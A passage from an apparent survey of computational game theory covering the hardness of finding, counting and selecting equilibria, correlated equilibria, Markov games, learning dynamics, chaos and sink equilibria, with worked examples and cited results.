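Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the game has no other equilibria, so it has a second one exactly when the formula has a solution. Deciding whether a second one exists is therefore NP-hard. It is also NP-hard to decide whether any equilibrium has a total payoff above 0, or whether there is one without opting out. No polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the best total payoff to within any constant factor unless P = NP, because it would have to distinguish a payoff of 0 from one of 2. Finding one equilibrium of this game, however, is trivial. With more than two players, many of these questions become ∃R-hard, according to *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025).

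Requiring an equilibrium to have a particular property sometimes makes finding one only slightly harder. In games without ties, every equilibrium has an index of +1 or −1. In the coordination game, the two pure equilibria have index +1, and the mixed one, which learners leave after any disturbance, has index −1. *Finding a Positive Index Nash Equilibrium is PPADS-Complete* (2026) shows that finding an equilibrium of index +1 is complete for PPADS, a class slightly above PPAD. The model problem for PPADS is a version of End of the Line in which the answer must be the end of a path, not the start of another.

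### Counting

In Conitzer and Sandholm's game, each satisfying assignment of the formula gives exactly one equilibrium, and there is one more in which the players opt out. The number of satisfying assignments is therefore the number of equilibria minus one, so counting equilibria is #P-hard.

The plainest way to list the equilibria of a two-player game is to try every pair of *supports*, the sets of actions that the players use with positive probability. Once the supports are fixed, linear equations give the probabilities that make all of a player's chosen actions equally good, and it remains to check that no other action is better. In games without ties, both players use the same number of actions in equilibrium. With 20 actions each, the number of pairs of equal-sized supports is

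(40 choose 20) − 1 = 137,846,528,819,

or about 1.4 × 10¹¹. A computer that checked a million pairs a second would finish in 38 hours. With 30 actions each it would need about 3,700 years, and with 1,000 there are about 10⁶⁰⁰ pairs. That is still far fewer than the 10²⁰⁷⁰ steps of the approximation algorithm at ε = 0.1, so an algorithm with a better growth rate can be worse at every size that anyone would care about.

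A complete list may also be too long to be useful. Suppose two players each choose one of 20 actions, and each gets a payoff of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. If both players mix equally over the same non-empty set of k actions, each action in the set has an expected payoff of 1/k and every other action has 0, so this is an equilibrium. All the game's equilibria have this form, and there are 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 of them. Under the replicator dynamic only the 20 pure ones are attractors, and by symmetry each attracts one twentieth of the starting points. The landscape of this game is much simpler than its list of equilibria, so a proof that equilibria are hard to count doesn't by itself show that attractors are hard to count.

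### Selecting one equilibrium

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed a rule for choosing one equilibrium as the forecast. It starts with a prior, which is a guess about how each player will behave, and finds each player's best reply to it. It then gradually shifts the players' beliefs from the prior to what the others are doing and follows the equilibrium as it changes.

In the coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1, suppose the prior gives A a probability of 0.4. Then A earns 0.8 and B earns 0.6, so both players start with A, and A's advantage grows as their beliefs shift. With a prior of 0.3, A earns 0.6 and B earns 0.7, and the procedure ends at B. The choice of equilibrium therefore depends on the prior, much as the result of learning depends on the starting point. The switch comes at a prior of one third, the same threshold that separated the basins when one population learned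 this game.

In larger games the path can double back and go through exponentially many stages. Goldberg and colleagues proved that finding its end is PSPACE-complete. The same is true of several other methods that deform an easy game into the real one, and the researchers suggest that this is a general principle. Together with their result on the Lemke–Howson algorithm, this shows that carrying out the standard selection rules is much harder, in the worst case, than finding an arbitrary equilibrium. Following such a rule also doesn't guarantee a good forecast, because real learners may not follow it and may never reach an equilibrium.

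### Zero-sum games and correlated equilibria

Two-player zero-sum games are easy because linear programming solves them and each player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium. Any equilibrium strategy for one player also forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. But few economic or social interactions are purely zero-sum.

A more general way out is to settle for a *correlated equilibrium*, an idea that Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a combination of actions from a known probability distribution and privately tells each player their part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if nobody gains by disobeying. A traffic light is a familiar example. For an explicit game the unknowns are the probabilities of the combinations, and every condition is linear in them. For each player, each recommended action a and each alternative b, the condition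 is

∑ P(a, others' actions) × [payoff of a − payoff of b] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the others might do. In a 20 × 20 game this makes 400 unknowns and 760 conditions, which an ordinary computer handles easily. The same program can also find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff, although the corresponding question for Nash equilibria is NP-hard.

Correlated equilibria give a vaguer forecast than Nash equilibria. In the coordination game, "both A with probability q, otherwise both B" is a correlated equilibrium for every q from 0 to 1, so the concept doesn't limit the odds of the two outcomes. Solving the linear program for the lowest and highest payoffs gives 2/3 and 2 per player, the same range as for the Nash equilibria. The landscape gave an average payoff of 5/3 for uniform starts in one population. A forecaster can still use correlated equilibria as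 bounds, though they don't identify where a process will settle. Every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated one, so if even the worst correlated equilibrium is acceptable, every Nash equilibrium is too.

Even correlated equilibria become hard to compute when players have too many strategies to list. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Golowich and Daskalakis, 2026) proves that finding an approximate one is PPAD-complete in polytope games, where each player chooses a point in a region bounded by linear inequalities. Games played in turns, such as poker, can also have too many strategies to list, because a full strategy specifies what to do in every situation. *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026) shows that finding an exact correlated equilibrium of such a game is no harder than PPAD, and that it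 is PPAD-hard if the mediator may randomise over only a limited number of combinations of strategies.

### Games with many states

In a *stochastic game*, also called a Markov game, the players' actions determine both their immediate payoffs and the next state of the game. Later payoffs are usually discounted by a fixed factor per step. A strategy is stationary if its probabilities depend only on the current state. A stochastic game with one state is an ordinary game played repeatedly, so finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard.

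Finding a stationary Nash equilibrium is still hard when the players move one at a time. *On the Complexity of Stationary Nash Equilibria* (2025) proves that the two-player version is PPAD-complete, and that it remains PPAD-hard when any error below about 0.0006 is allowed. With three players, a game's only stationary equilibrium may have irrational probabilities. With four, finding one is at least as hard as comparing a sum of square roots with a given number, which is not known to be in NP.

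Correlation makes equilibria easier to compute in ordinary games, but it doesn't help in the same way in Markov games. The usual relaxation is a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which players decide whether to follow their recommendation before they hear it. If only one player acts in each state, there are no simultaneous choices to correlate, so a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is equivalent to a Nash equilibrium. Earlier hardness proofs relied on this equivalence. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) shows that the problem is PPAD-complete even without it, with just two players, two actions and one player controlling the moves between states. If the equilibrium condition has to hold only at the start of the game and not in every state, the hardness proof for constant error depends on PCP for PPAD.

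*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) reports that players can learn a coarse correlated equilibrium in polynomial time if stationarity is dropped, so that strategies may change from one step to the next. The forecast is then a schedule of changing behaviour rather than a fixed rule for each state, and it does not determine which of many such schedules the players will follow. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (2026) gives an algorithm that takes slightly more than polynomial time to find coarse correlated equilibria that mix only a limited number of independent strategies. It argues that a polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely, because such an algorithm would also find approximate Nash equilibria of ordinary two-player games.

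## Predicting the course of learning in a game

Hardness results don't refute a common defense of the Nash equilibrium, that players will eventually reach it through learning. As Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) point out in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, a process can have steps that are quick to compute and still converge, after a very long time, to a point that is PSPACE-hard to find. The claim therefore has to be tested on the learning dynamics themselves. In 2003, Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell showed that when players know only their own payoffs, deterministic learning rules cannot always reach equilibrium, even in games that have only one.

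### A game with a loop of equilibria

Milionis and colleagues put no limit on what the players know or how much they can compute. They use a two-player game from a 1986 paper by Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens. In each cell, the row player's payoff comes first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

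If the column player chooses B, the row player gets 0 from every action, so all three actions are best replies to B. This makes the game *degenerate*, meaning that some strategy that mixes k actions has more than k best replies. Ties like this can produce continuous lines of equilibria. In this game, the lines form a closed loop with six corners: AA, AC, BC, BB, CB, CA and back to AA, with the row player's action first. Along each side, one player gradually shifts from one action to another while the other keeps the same action.

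The theorem sets three requirements for a dynamic that converges to equilibrium. Players at a Nash equilibrium must stay there, a continuous height function must fall along every path outside the equilibria, and equilibria that are connected to one another must all have the same height. No dynamic meets all three in this game, whether time is continuous or discrete.

The proof depends on the hole in the middle of the loop. The players' mixed strategies fill a four-dimensional solid without holes, so any loop in it can shrink to a point. If some dynamic met the requirements, all paths would descend towards the loop of equilibria, and after a long enough time T the dynamic would have moved every state into a thin tube around it. Running the dynamic for time T from every stage of the loop's shrinking would therefore move all the stages into the tube. The first stage is the loop itself, which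 wouldn't move because it consists of equilibria. The loop would then have shrunk to a point without leaving the tube, which is impossible for a loop that runs once around it. Milionis and colleagues express this argument with the Conley index, an algebraic description of the holes around an attractor.

Even in this game, players can follow a dynamic that leads from every starting point to a Nash equilibrium. They could choose one equilibrium, move straight towards it, and stop if they meet another on the way. The theorem does not rule this out, because the dynamic lacks the required height function. The theorem is therefore weaker than Milionis and colleagues suggested in a 2022 preprint, where they summarised it as showing that some starting points cannot end up at a Nash equilibrium.

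The height requirement excludes dynamics that small disturbances can turn into endless cycling, as a simpler example shows. In this example, every point on the edge of a disc is an equilibrium, and every state inside the disc moves upwards, slowing to a halt at the edge. Without disturbances, all paths end at an equilibrium. But if small disturbances push the players along the edge from the top to the bottom, and then slightly inwards, the dynamic carries them up across the disc again, and this can repeat forever.

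The proof needs a degenerate game because the equilibria of a non-degenerate game are isolated points. In a non-degenerate game, players can move straight towards a chosen equilibrium at a speed proportional to the total they could gain by deviating, so they stop at any equilibrium. The squared distance to the chosen equilibrium is then a valid height function. The other equilibria have different heights from the chosen one, which the requirements allow because they are not connected to it. In the Kohlberg–Mertens game, however, some paths would have to descend from one equilibrium to another of the same height.

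Almost all games are non-degenerate, in the sense that a small random change to the payoffs removes any ties between them. Ties are still common in practice. Writing a turn-based game as a payoff table produces many of them, because strategies that differ only in situations that never arise earn the same payoff.

Milionis and colleagues also extend the theorem to approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the approximate equilibria of the Kohlberg–Mertens game form a thickened loop for errors of up to about 0.09. The loop's hole survives small changes to the payoffs, so the extended theorem also covers non-degenerate games close to the original. But it assumes that players stop at every approximate equilibrium, and a player who could still gain 0.09 has no reason to stop. The hole closes at an error between 0.09 and 0.12, and the argument fails beyond that point.

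### The cost of a single step

Players can't move straight towards an equilibrium unless they know where one is. Biggar and colleagues therefore ask whether a dynamic can converge to equilibrium in every game and be *locally tractable*, meaning that each step takes polynomial time to compute.

No fast program can compute the steps of the straight-line dynamic in every game unless P = PPAD. If one could, anyone could run it once, at any state, and then find an equilibrium by searching the line along which the state moves. The search is quick in a two-player game because a line through the space of strategies involves at most three pairs of supports, one along its interior and one at each end, and each pair is quick to check.

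Biggar and colleagues also construct a convergent dynamic in which several equilibria can be attracting. They order a game's equilibria along some direction and place a flat wall, perpendicular to that direction, through every second one. States on a wall move towards the equilibrium on it, and states between walls move towards the equilibrium between them. Paths between walls bend near the walls to keep the dynamic continuous.

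In the two-player coordination game with payoffs of 2 and 1, the only wall passes through the mixed equilibrium. If it is perpendicular to the diagonal that joins the pure equilibria, the basin of A covers 7/9 of the square, or about 0.78, compared with 0.74 under the replicator dynamic. Ordering the equilibria by one player's probability of playing A reduces the basin's share to 2/3. A forecaster who knew only that the players would reach an equilibrium therefore wouldn't know which one.

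Computing a step of this dynamic is hard for another reason. If a game has only one equilibrium, there are no walls and every state moves straight towards it. If it has several, the direction of motion at a random state almost certainly points towards none of them. We could therefore use a fast program for the steps, combined with the line search, to determine whether a game has more than one equilibrium. That question is NP-hard, so NP would equal RP, the class of yes-or-no problems that a fast randomised method can solve with only a small chance of missing a "yes". Most theorists consider this very unlikely.

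These two results cover only the two families of dynamics. The earlier result on height functions is more general. Unless PPAD = CLS, a dynamic that leads to equilibrium in every game and its height function cannot both be quick to compute. The proof assumes that play arrives exactly at an equilibrium after finitely many steps, whereas many learning rules only approach one. The result also does not rule out a dynamic whose steps are easy to compute but whose height function is not.

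Biggar and colleagues' *Impossibility Conjecture* would remove the condition about height functions. It states that if a locally tractable dynamic converges to a Nash equilibrium in every game, then P = PPAD. They believe it mainly because decades of searching have produced no such dynamic. Simulating such a dynamic can't prove the conjecture, because the dynamic might take exponentially many steps to converge.

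The two proofs about specific families use a *black-box* method, which relies only on the outputs of the dynamic's program at chosen states. Biggar and colleagues prove that this method cannot prove the general conjecture, assuming P ≠ PPAD. They imagine a prover, Bob, who must find an approximate equilibrium in polynomial time by asking an adversary, Alice, for the dynamic's step at various states. Alice always answers with a tiny step that raises the probabilities of actions with above-average payoffs. Bob could compute these steps himself, so her answers don't help him.

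Alice must then describe a convergent dynamic that agrees with all her answers. She has unlimited computing power, so she finds an equilibrium and sends every state straight to it, except inside exponentially small balls around the states Bob asked about. Inside each ball, she blends this motion with her earlier answer. Play can't cycle among the balls, because her equilibrium would then lie almost exactly on a line through two states known to Bob, and he could have found an approximate equilibrium by searching that line.

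Alice's dynamic takes a tiny step from some points and jumps across the space from others exponentially close to them. A black-box proof might therefore still work for dynamics that cannot change so abruptly. This would prove a weaker conjecture that still covers many plausible models of learning.

### A Turing machine inside a game

A forecaster may want to know whether play will ever enter a given region, such as the states in which a price exceeds some limit, even if it never settles there. Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2022) prove in *No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* that this can be undecidable under the replicator dynamic. They construct a game that can simulate any *Turing machine*, a simple model of a computer that follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape. The result follows because it is undecidable whether such a machine ever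 stops.

Andrade and colleagues start from equations that Robert Cardona and colleagues devised to imitate a Turing machine by motion on a 17-dimensional sphere. The starting point encodes the machine's input, and the path enters a particular region exactly when the machine stops with a particular output. Andrade and colleagues extend the motion to the space around the sphere. If s is the squared distance from the centre, their extra term gives

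s′ = 2s(1 − s),

which brings every path that starts away from the centre towards the sphere, where s = 1. They then shift the whole system so that all the variables are positive.

The last step turns these equations into a game. The construction treats each product of variables in the equations, such as x²y, as a new variable. The growth rate of every product is then a constant plus a weighted sum of the products. The replicator dynamic has nearly the same form, with each action's growth rate equal to a weighted sum of the action probabilities minus the average payoff. A change of variables makes the two match. The resulting game has one action for each product and one extra action, and its payoffs take the place of the weights.

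Andrade and colleagues show that the resulting game needs at most (76 choose 18) + 1 actions, or about 1.25 × 10¹⁷. Its payoff table could have over 10³⁴ entries. They think the bound on actions is much higher than necessary, but the proof doesn't show that there is a game with undecidable behaviour small enough to write down.

The theorem does not establish their further conclusion that it is undecidable whether learning converges to equilibrium. They reason that this is a special case of asking whether play reaches a region, but a special case of an undecidable problem can be decidable, and the regions in the proof represent a machine's outputs, not the surroundings of an equilibrium. The theorem may also be compatible with Biggar and colleagues' conjecture that a fast algorithm can identify which attractor the replicator dynamic leads to from a given start, because two paths can visit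 different regions and end in the same attractor.

### Finite precision and noise

The undecidability depends on infinitely precise probabilities, because they must encode everything on the machine's tape, which has no maximum length. If a computer stores the probabilities in a fixed number of bits and updates them by a fixed rule, the course of play is decidable, as it is for any process with limited memory.

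Real learning algorithms also move in discrete steps. *Multiplicative weights*, the standard discrete version of the replicator dynamic, multiplies each action's probability by a factor that depends on its payoff, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Andrade and colleagues prove that, for any fixed k, multiplicative weights with a small enough step size can imitate every machine whose stopping can be decided within k steps of computation. Their bound on its deviation from the replicator dynamic grows exponentially with the number of rounds, so the proof doesn't extend to computations of unlimited length. It remains open whether multiplicative weights can imitate unlimited computations when the probabilities are exact. Even the limited result suggests that predicting play can take about as much work as running a long computation.

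Random noise also limits how much information a state can hold. If noise of about 10⁻⁶ affects each of 18 variables that range from 0 to 1, anything stored beyond the sixth decimal place is soon lost, which leaves about 360 bits. Whether the path enters a region then becomes a question of probability. A forecaster could estimate that probability by dividing the space into cells of width 10⁻⁶ and calculating the odds of moving between them. Noise can therefore make the question decidable, but answering it this way would be impractical because there would be 10¹⁰⁸ cells.

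The impossibility theorem does not cover random dynamics either. Milionis and colleagues note that players who keep jumping to random states will eventually get arbitrarily close to an equilibrium, although this takes exponential time. But noise can also move players out of an attractor. In the one-population coordination game, a population that plays B switches to A once a disturbance raises the share of A above one third. The opposite switch requires a disturbance that moves more than two thirds of the A-players to B, so long-run play under small, frequent disturbances should favour A.

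### Chaos and the forecast horizon

In chaotic play, two nearly identical starts lead to very different paths. Their average rate of separation is the *Lyapunov exponent*, written λ. *Temporal horizons in forecasting* (2025) gives the standard relationship: a small initial error grows in proportion to e^(λt). A forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest value that the forecaster can tolerate, so the forecast horizon is

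T ≈ ln(tolerance / initial error) / λ.

With λ = 1 and a tolerance of 0.1, an initial error of 10⁻³ gives a horizon of ln 100, or about 4.6 time units. Measuring the starting point a thousand times more precisely, to within 10⁻⁶, extends the horizon only to 11.5. A forecast for 100 time units would require an initial error of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵. The formula holds only while the error is small. Because λ is an average, the horizon also varies from one starting point to another.

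Chaos limits forecasts differently from computational hardness. The number of correct digits needed grows only in proportion to the length of the forecast, by about 43 digits per 100 time units when λ = 1. If the starting point and the rule are known exactly, a computer can usually follow the path with a modest amount of computation. But nobody can measure the players' probabilities or the payoffs to 45 decimal places.

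Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) gave an early example of chaotic learning in *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*. They showed that players of zero-sum rock–paper–scissors can follow simple or chaotic paths, depending on where they start. According to *The Nash Equilibrium Revisited* (2007), the two kinds of path are so finely interwoven that nobody can predict which will follow from an arbitrary start. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that convergence becomes rarer in random games as players are added, so chaos is not confined to special games.

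Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues (2026) give a detailed account of a chaotic game in *Natural Invariant Measures for Chaotic Game Dynamics*. A population of size N chooses between two roads, and the cost of each road is proportional to its traffic. Let x be the share that takes the first road, and b the share at which both roads cost the same, which is the game's mixed Nash equilibrium. Everyone learns by multiplicative weights, so each round multiplies the odds x/(1 − x) by

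e^(−a(x − b)),

where a increases with both the learning rate and the population. If too many people take the first road, the next round moves some of them to the second.

A small deviation from equilibrium is multiplied by 1 − ab(1 − b) each round. If a is below 2/(b(1 − b)), play converges to the equilibrium from every starting point strictly between 0 and 1. Above that value, people overreact so strongly that nearby play moves away from the equilibrium. For two identical roads the threshold is a = 8, which corresponds to N ≈ 796 at a learning rate of 0.01, so population growth alone can make the traffic unstable.

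Bielawski and colleagues present numerical evidence that play is chaotic, with no attracting cycle, near a = 31.047 and b = 0.374875. At these values, a small deviation from equilibrium grows to about 6.3 times its size in one round. If 40% of people start on the first road, its share in the next five rounds is about 23%, 96%, 0.00003%, 3% and 99.9%.

A game can be provably chaotic even when typical play is predictable. Earlier work proved that this game exhibits *Li–Yorke chaos*, which requires only that some set of starting points behave erratically, and that set may have zero volume. When b is a fraction k/n in lowest terms and a is large enough, almost every starting point leads to a cycle of n rounds, which is easy to forecast.

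Some averages remain predictable even in the chaotic cases. From any start strictly between 0 and 1, the long-run average of x is b, so a forecaster can predict the average traffic on each road without following the path. Average traffic doesn't determine the average cost per person, because cost rises steeply when everyone crowds onto one road. With identical roads and a = 30, nearly the whole population alternates between them. Each road carries half the traffic on average, as in equilibrium, but the average cost is almost twice as high. By contrast, *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* explains that in zero-sum rock–paper–scissors, chaos under the replicator dynamic doesn't reduce the players' average payoffs.

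Bielawski and colleagues forecast the average cost using a *natural invariant measure*, which gives the long-run share of time that play spends in each part of the space and is the same for all typical starts in some region. A game can have several such measures. At a = 26 and b = 0.3868, for example, some starts lead to a cycle of four rounds and others to a cycle of six. Both cycles have the same average traffic, but their average costs can differ, so forecasting the cost still requires knowing which basin play starts in.

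## Sink equilibria and the length of a game's description

Even when nobody can trace the path of play, it may be possible to list the sets where play can end up. For a game written out as a payoff table, a simple graph called the *response graph* gives a first approximation of that list. Its points are the combinations of pure actions, and an arrow leads from one combination to another if a single player can make the change alone without losing by it. A *sink equilibrium*, or sink for short, is a set of combinations that can all reach one another along arrows and that no arrow leaves. Michel Goemans, Vahab Mirrokni and Adrian Vetta introduced the idea in 2005.

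In the coordination game that pays each player 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B, arrows lead from each mismatch to both AA and BB, and no arrow leaves either match. The game therefore has two sinks, AA and BB. In matching pennies, the arrows run in a circle through all four combinations, so the whole graph is one sink. Every game has at least one sink. Separate groups of mutually reachable combinations can't lead to one another in a circle, so at least one group has no arrows leaving it.

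### Why every attractor contains a sink

Biggar and Shames proved that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink. Their argument uses the fact that an action with probability zero stays at zero under the dynamic. If only one player is mixing, and only between two actions, the probability shifts towards the action with the higher payoff, so play moves along an arrow. An attractor that contains a pure combination must therefore contain everything reachable from it along the arrows, because a small disturbance is enough to start the move.

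The remaining step is to show that every attractor contains a pure combination. After a change of variables, the replicator dynamic preserves the volume of any region of states in which all the players use all their actions. If an attractor contained only such states, the volume of the region around it would have to shrink, so no such attractor exists. Every attractor therefore includes states in which some action has probability zero. Those states belong to a smaller game, where the same argument applies, and repeating it removes actions until each player has only one left.

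An attractor also contains every mixed state that gives positive probability only to combinations in its sink. A game therefore can't have more separate attractors than sinks. If the game has no ties, small errors in the payoffs don't change the sinks, which helps a forecaster who knows the payoffs only roughly.

### Sinks that are not attractors

Biggar and Shames conjectured that each sink corresponds to exactly one attractor. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) gives counterexamples. One has three players with 3, 3 and 2 actions, and the conjecture fails because of a part of the game where each player has two actions, 0 and 1. In that part, action 1 earns a player 1 more than action 0 if the other two players choose the same action, and 1 less if they choose different actions.

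From 000, any one player gains by switching to 1. Once someone has switched, the other two each see a disagreement and prefer to stay at 0. The arrows from 000 therefore lead to 100, 010 and 001 but never to 111. The rest of the game provides a way back to 000, so 000 belongs to one sink and 111 to another.

Now let all three players start with the same probability w of playing 1. By symmetry their probabilities stay equal, and the replicator dynamic becomes

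w′ = w(1 − w)(2w − 1)².

The right-hand side is zero at 0, ½ and 1, and positive in between. Play that starts just above 0 rises to ½, and play that starts just above ½ rises to 1. An attractor that contains 000 must attract nearby states, so it must also contain the midpoint and, for the same reason, 111. The two sinks therefore can't belong to separate attractors, even though no path in the graph leads from the first to the second.

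Biggar and Papadimitriou also found a two-player counterexample in which play leaves a sink through a series of mixed equilibria. Their proof works only for some payoffs, so the arrows alone may not determine the attractors.

For two players, they give a test that often rules out such escapes. It considers any two actions per player for which exactly three of the four resulting combinations lie in the sink. From the combination diagonally opposite the one outside, each player can move alone to one of the other two. If the players' gains from these moves have a positive sum, counting losses as negative, the starting combination is a *weak local source*. When a sink has no weak local sources, the sink together with the mixed states built from its combinations is always an attractor. The proof uses the total probability of all combinations outside the sink as a height function, which keeps falling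 near the sink.

The test is quick because a 20 × 20 game has only 190² = 36,100 ways to choose two actions for each player. Zero-sum games never have weak local sources, so their sinks give their attractors exactly. If a sink has a weak local source, play may or may not escape it, and Biggar and Papadimitriou leave open how to tell which.

### Cycles that learners settle into

Some sinks are cycles. In the game below, the row player wants to match the column player, who wants to be one step ahead in the order A, B, C, A. The row player's payoff comes first.

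| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **C** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

The only sink is the cycle AA, AB, BB, BC, CC, CA and back to AA. The game has a Nash equilibrium in which both players choose each action equally often and earn 1 each on average. On the cycle, each player's payoff alternates between 2 and 1, so neither ever does worse than in that equilibrium.

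Lloyd Shapley used a game of this kind in 1964 to show that *fictitious play* need not converge. In fictitious play, each player keeps a running total of what each action would have earned against the opponent's past play, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose play begins at AA, with the column player's total for A 1 ahead of those for B and C, and the row player's totals for A and C level and 1 ahead of that for B. After 1 unit of time, the column player's total for B catches up with that for A, and play moves to AB. The six stages of the first lap last 1, 3, 8, 20, 51 and 130 units. After that, each stage lasts about 2.55 times as long as the one before, so each lap takes about 273 times as long as the last. The players' average behaviour never settles, because the latest stage always outweighs most of the history before it.

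Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026), in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, turn this calculation into a general test of whether a cycle is stable. While play stays at one combination, each action's total grows at a constant rate, so the totals at the next switch are a fixed matrix times the totals at the previous one. Multiplying the matrices for all the switches gives one matrix for the lap. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. The cycle is stable if one eigenvalue of the lap's matrix is real, exceeds 1 and is larger in absolute value than all the others, and if totals in the corresponding direction make the players follow the cycle and spend time at every stage. In the game above, that eigenvalue is about 273. The test takes time polynomial in the size of the game and the length of the cycle.

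The same cycles are stable under the replicator dynamic, in which players choose each action with probability proportional to e raised to the action's total. Once one action is far ahead, they choose it almost always, much as in fictitious play. Matching pennies is a borderline case because its four-stage cycle has a lap factor of exactly 1. Under the replicator dynamic, play in this game circles the equilibrium without moving toward or away from the cycle of pure combinations.

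A cycle of more than four combinations that forms a whole sink is an attractor of the replicator dynamic, whatever the payoffs. If the cycle has only four combinations, as in matching pennies, the attractor also includes every mixture of the two actions that each of the two players uses in the cycle. Most other stable cycles are not attractors, because they draw in nearby states in which players use all their actions, but some nearby states in which players have given up an action do not approach them. Such a cycle can lie inside a larger attractor, so a forecaster who lists only attractors may miss the more specific behaviour that play settles into.

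Testing a cycle is easier than finding one. Biggar and Papadimitriou say that finding a stable cycle is in NP and ask whether it is in P or NP-complete. But they note that a cycle may visit the same combination several times and that its length has no limit in terms of the game's size. A cycle can serve as the short proof that NP requires only if some stable cycle is short, so the NP claim seems to need a bound on length.

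### The odds of reaching each sink

*Swim till You Sink* (Hakim, Milionis and colleagues, 2024) shows how to quickly find all the sinks of an explicit game and how to assign each one a probability.

Standard graph algorithms find sinks in time proportional to the number of arrows, but a response graph can have many more arrows than the game has payoffs. If the other players' actions are fixed, a player with 100 actions has 4,950 pairs of actions, each joined by an arrow. Hakim and colleagues sort the actions by payoff and draw an arrow only from each action to the next better one, with a few more for ties. At most 150 arrows can replace the 4,950 because each combination of the players' actions can still reach the same others. The search for sinks then takes time nearly proportional to the size of the payoff table.

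To get probabilities, they replace learning with a random walk on the graph. At each step one player switches, and the probability of a switch is proportional to how much that player gains. The *hitting probability* of a sink is the probability that the walk ends there. If h(u) is this probability from the combination u, and p(u, v) is the probability of stepping from u to v, then outside the sinks

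h(u) = ∑ p(u, v) h(v),

where the sum runs over all v. In the chosen sink h is 1, and in every other sink it is 0.

In the coordination game, suppose player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. Player 2 would gain 2 by switching to A, and player 1 would gain 1 by switching to B. The walk therefore reaches AA with probability 2/3 and BB with probability 1/3. The other mismatch gives the same odds. If all four pure combinations are equally likely as starting points, the probability of ending at AA is

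¼ · 1 + ½ · ⅔ = 7/12,

and the probability of ending at BB is 5/12.

Hakim and colleagues describe the walk as the limit of a noisy replicator dynamic when the noise vanishes and the start approaches a pure combination, but they don't spell out a proof. Without noise, the replicator dynamic gives quite different odds. Near this mismatch, player 1 plays B with a small probability p, and player 2 plays A with a small probability q. The exact border between the basins, which Panageas and Piliouras derived, is then approximately q = p². Almost every nearby start has q above p² and leads to AA. If p and q are each uniform between 0 and 0.1, about 3% of starts lead to BB, compared with 33% for the walk.

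The difference arises because, under the replicator dynamic, the odds of player 2's better action grow exponentially at twice the rate of player 1's, so player 2 almost always switches first. Starts close to the four pure combinations would end at AA about three quarters of the time, and uniformly distributed mixed starts do so with probability 0.7364, as calculated earlier. The random walk's exact figure of 7/12 is therefore a poor estimate for this learning dynamic.

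### Ties

When two actions give a player the same payoff, the player has no incentive to switch between them. Hakim and colleagues model the player as drifting between them at random in tiny steps. With steps of size σ, crossing from one action to the other takes about 1/σ² steps, so moves along tie arrows should be much slower than moves along ordinary ones. They therefore give each tie arrow a probability proportional to ε and study the hitting probabilities as ε goes to zero.

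For example, let player 1 earn 1 for any match, and let player 2 earn 1 only if both choose B. All other payoffs are zero. AA is a Nash equilibrium, since player 1 would lose by switching and player 2 would gain nothing. But the tie lets player 2 drift to B, after which player 1 gains by moving to B too. No arrow leaves BB, so it is the only sink, and the walk reaches it with probability 1 from every combination. Without noise, the replicator dynamic can instead settle where player 1 plays A and player 2 still mixes A and B. The walk predicts play only over periods long enough for random drift to matter.

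In this game AA is a *pseudosink*, a group of combinations that can reach one another by ordinary arrows, with only tie arrows leading out of the group. The walk stays in a pseudosink for so long that where it entered doesn't affect where it leaves. Its chance of leaving by a particular tie arrow depends on the share of time it spends at the combination where that arrow begins. If it spends three quarters of its time at one combination and a quarter at another, and one tie arrow of equal weight leads out of each, it leaves from the first with probability 3/4.

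The algorithm collapses each pseudosink into a single point and turns the ties that leave it into ordinary arrows with these probabilities. This can create new pseudosinks, so the algorithm repeats the step. Each round lowers, by at least one, the greatest number of ties that any combination needs to reach a sink. Once no combination needs any, the remaining ties don't affect the odds, so the algorithm deletes them and solves the equations for h.

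The main theorem bounds the running time by |E|^(4/3), up to a constant factor, where |E| is the number of arrows. The accompanying analysis suggests a bound closer to |E|. A two-player game with 1,000 actions per player and no ties has about 10⁹ arrows, so even the weaker bound is about 10¹² steps, which is feasible.

### Mixed starting points

The algorithm covers only pure starting combinations, so Hakim and colleagues used simulation for mixed starts. In each step of their noisy dynamic, players move slightly towards their best responses among the actions they still use, and random noise shifts them a little further. In games with random payoffs, they drew starting points, usually uniformly, ran the dynamic several times from each (40 times in one example), and averaged the resulting distributions over sinks.

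They ran the experiments on a laptop, varying both the number of players and the number of actions from 2 to 12. Not every pairing of the two is feasible, since a game with 12 players and 12 actions each has about 9 × 10¹² combinations of pure strategies. They counted an estimate as good enough once the running average and the average at the end of the experiment differed by at most 1 percentage point in the probability they assigned to any set of outcomes.

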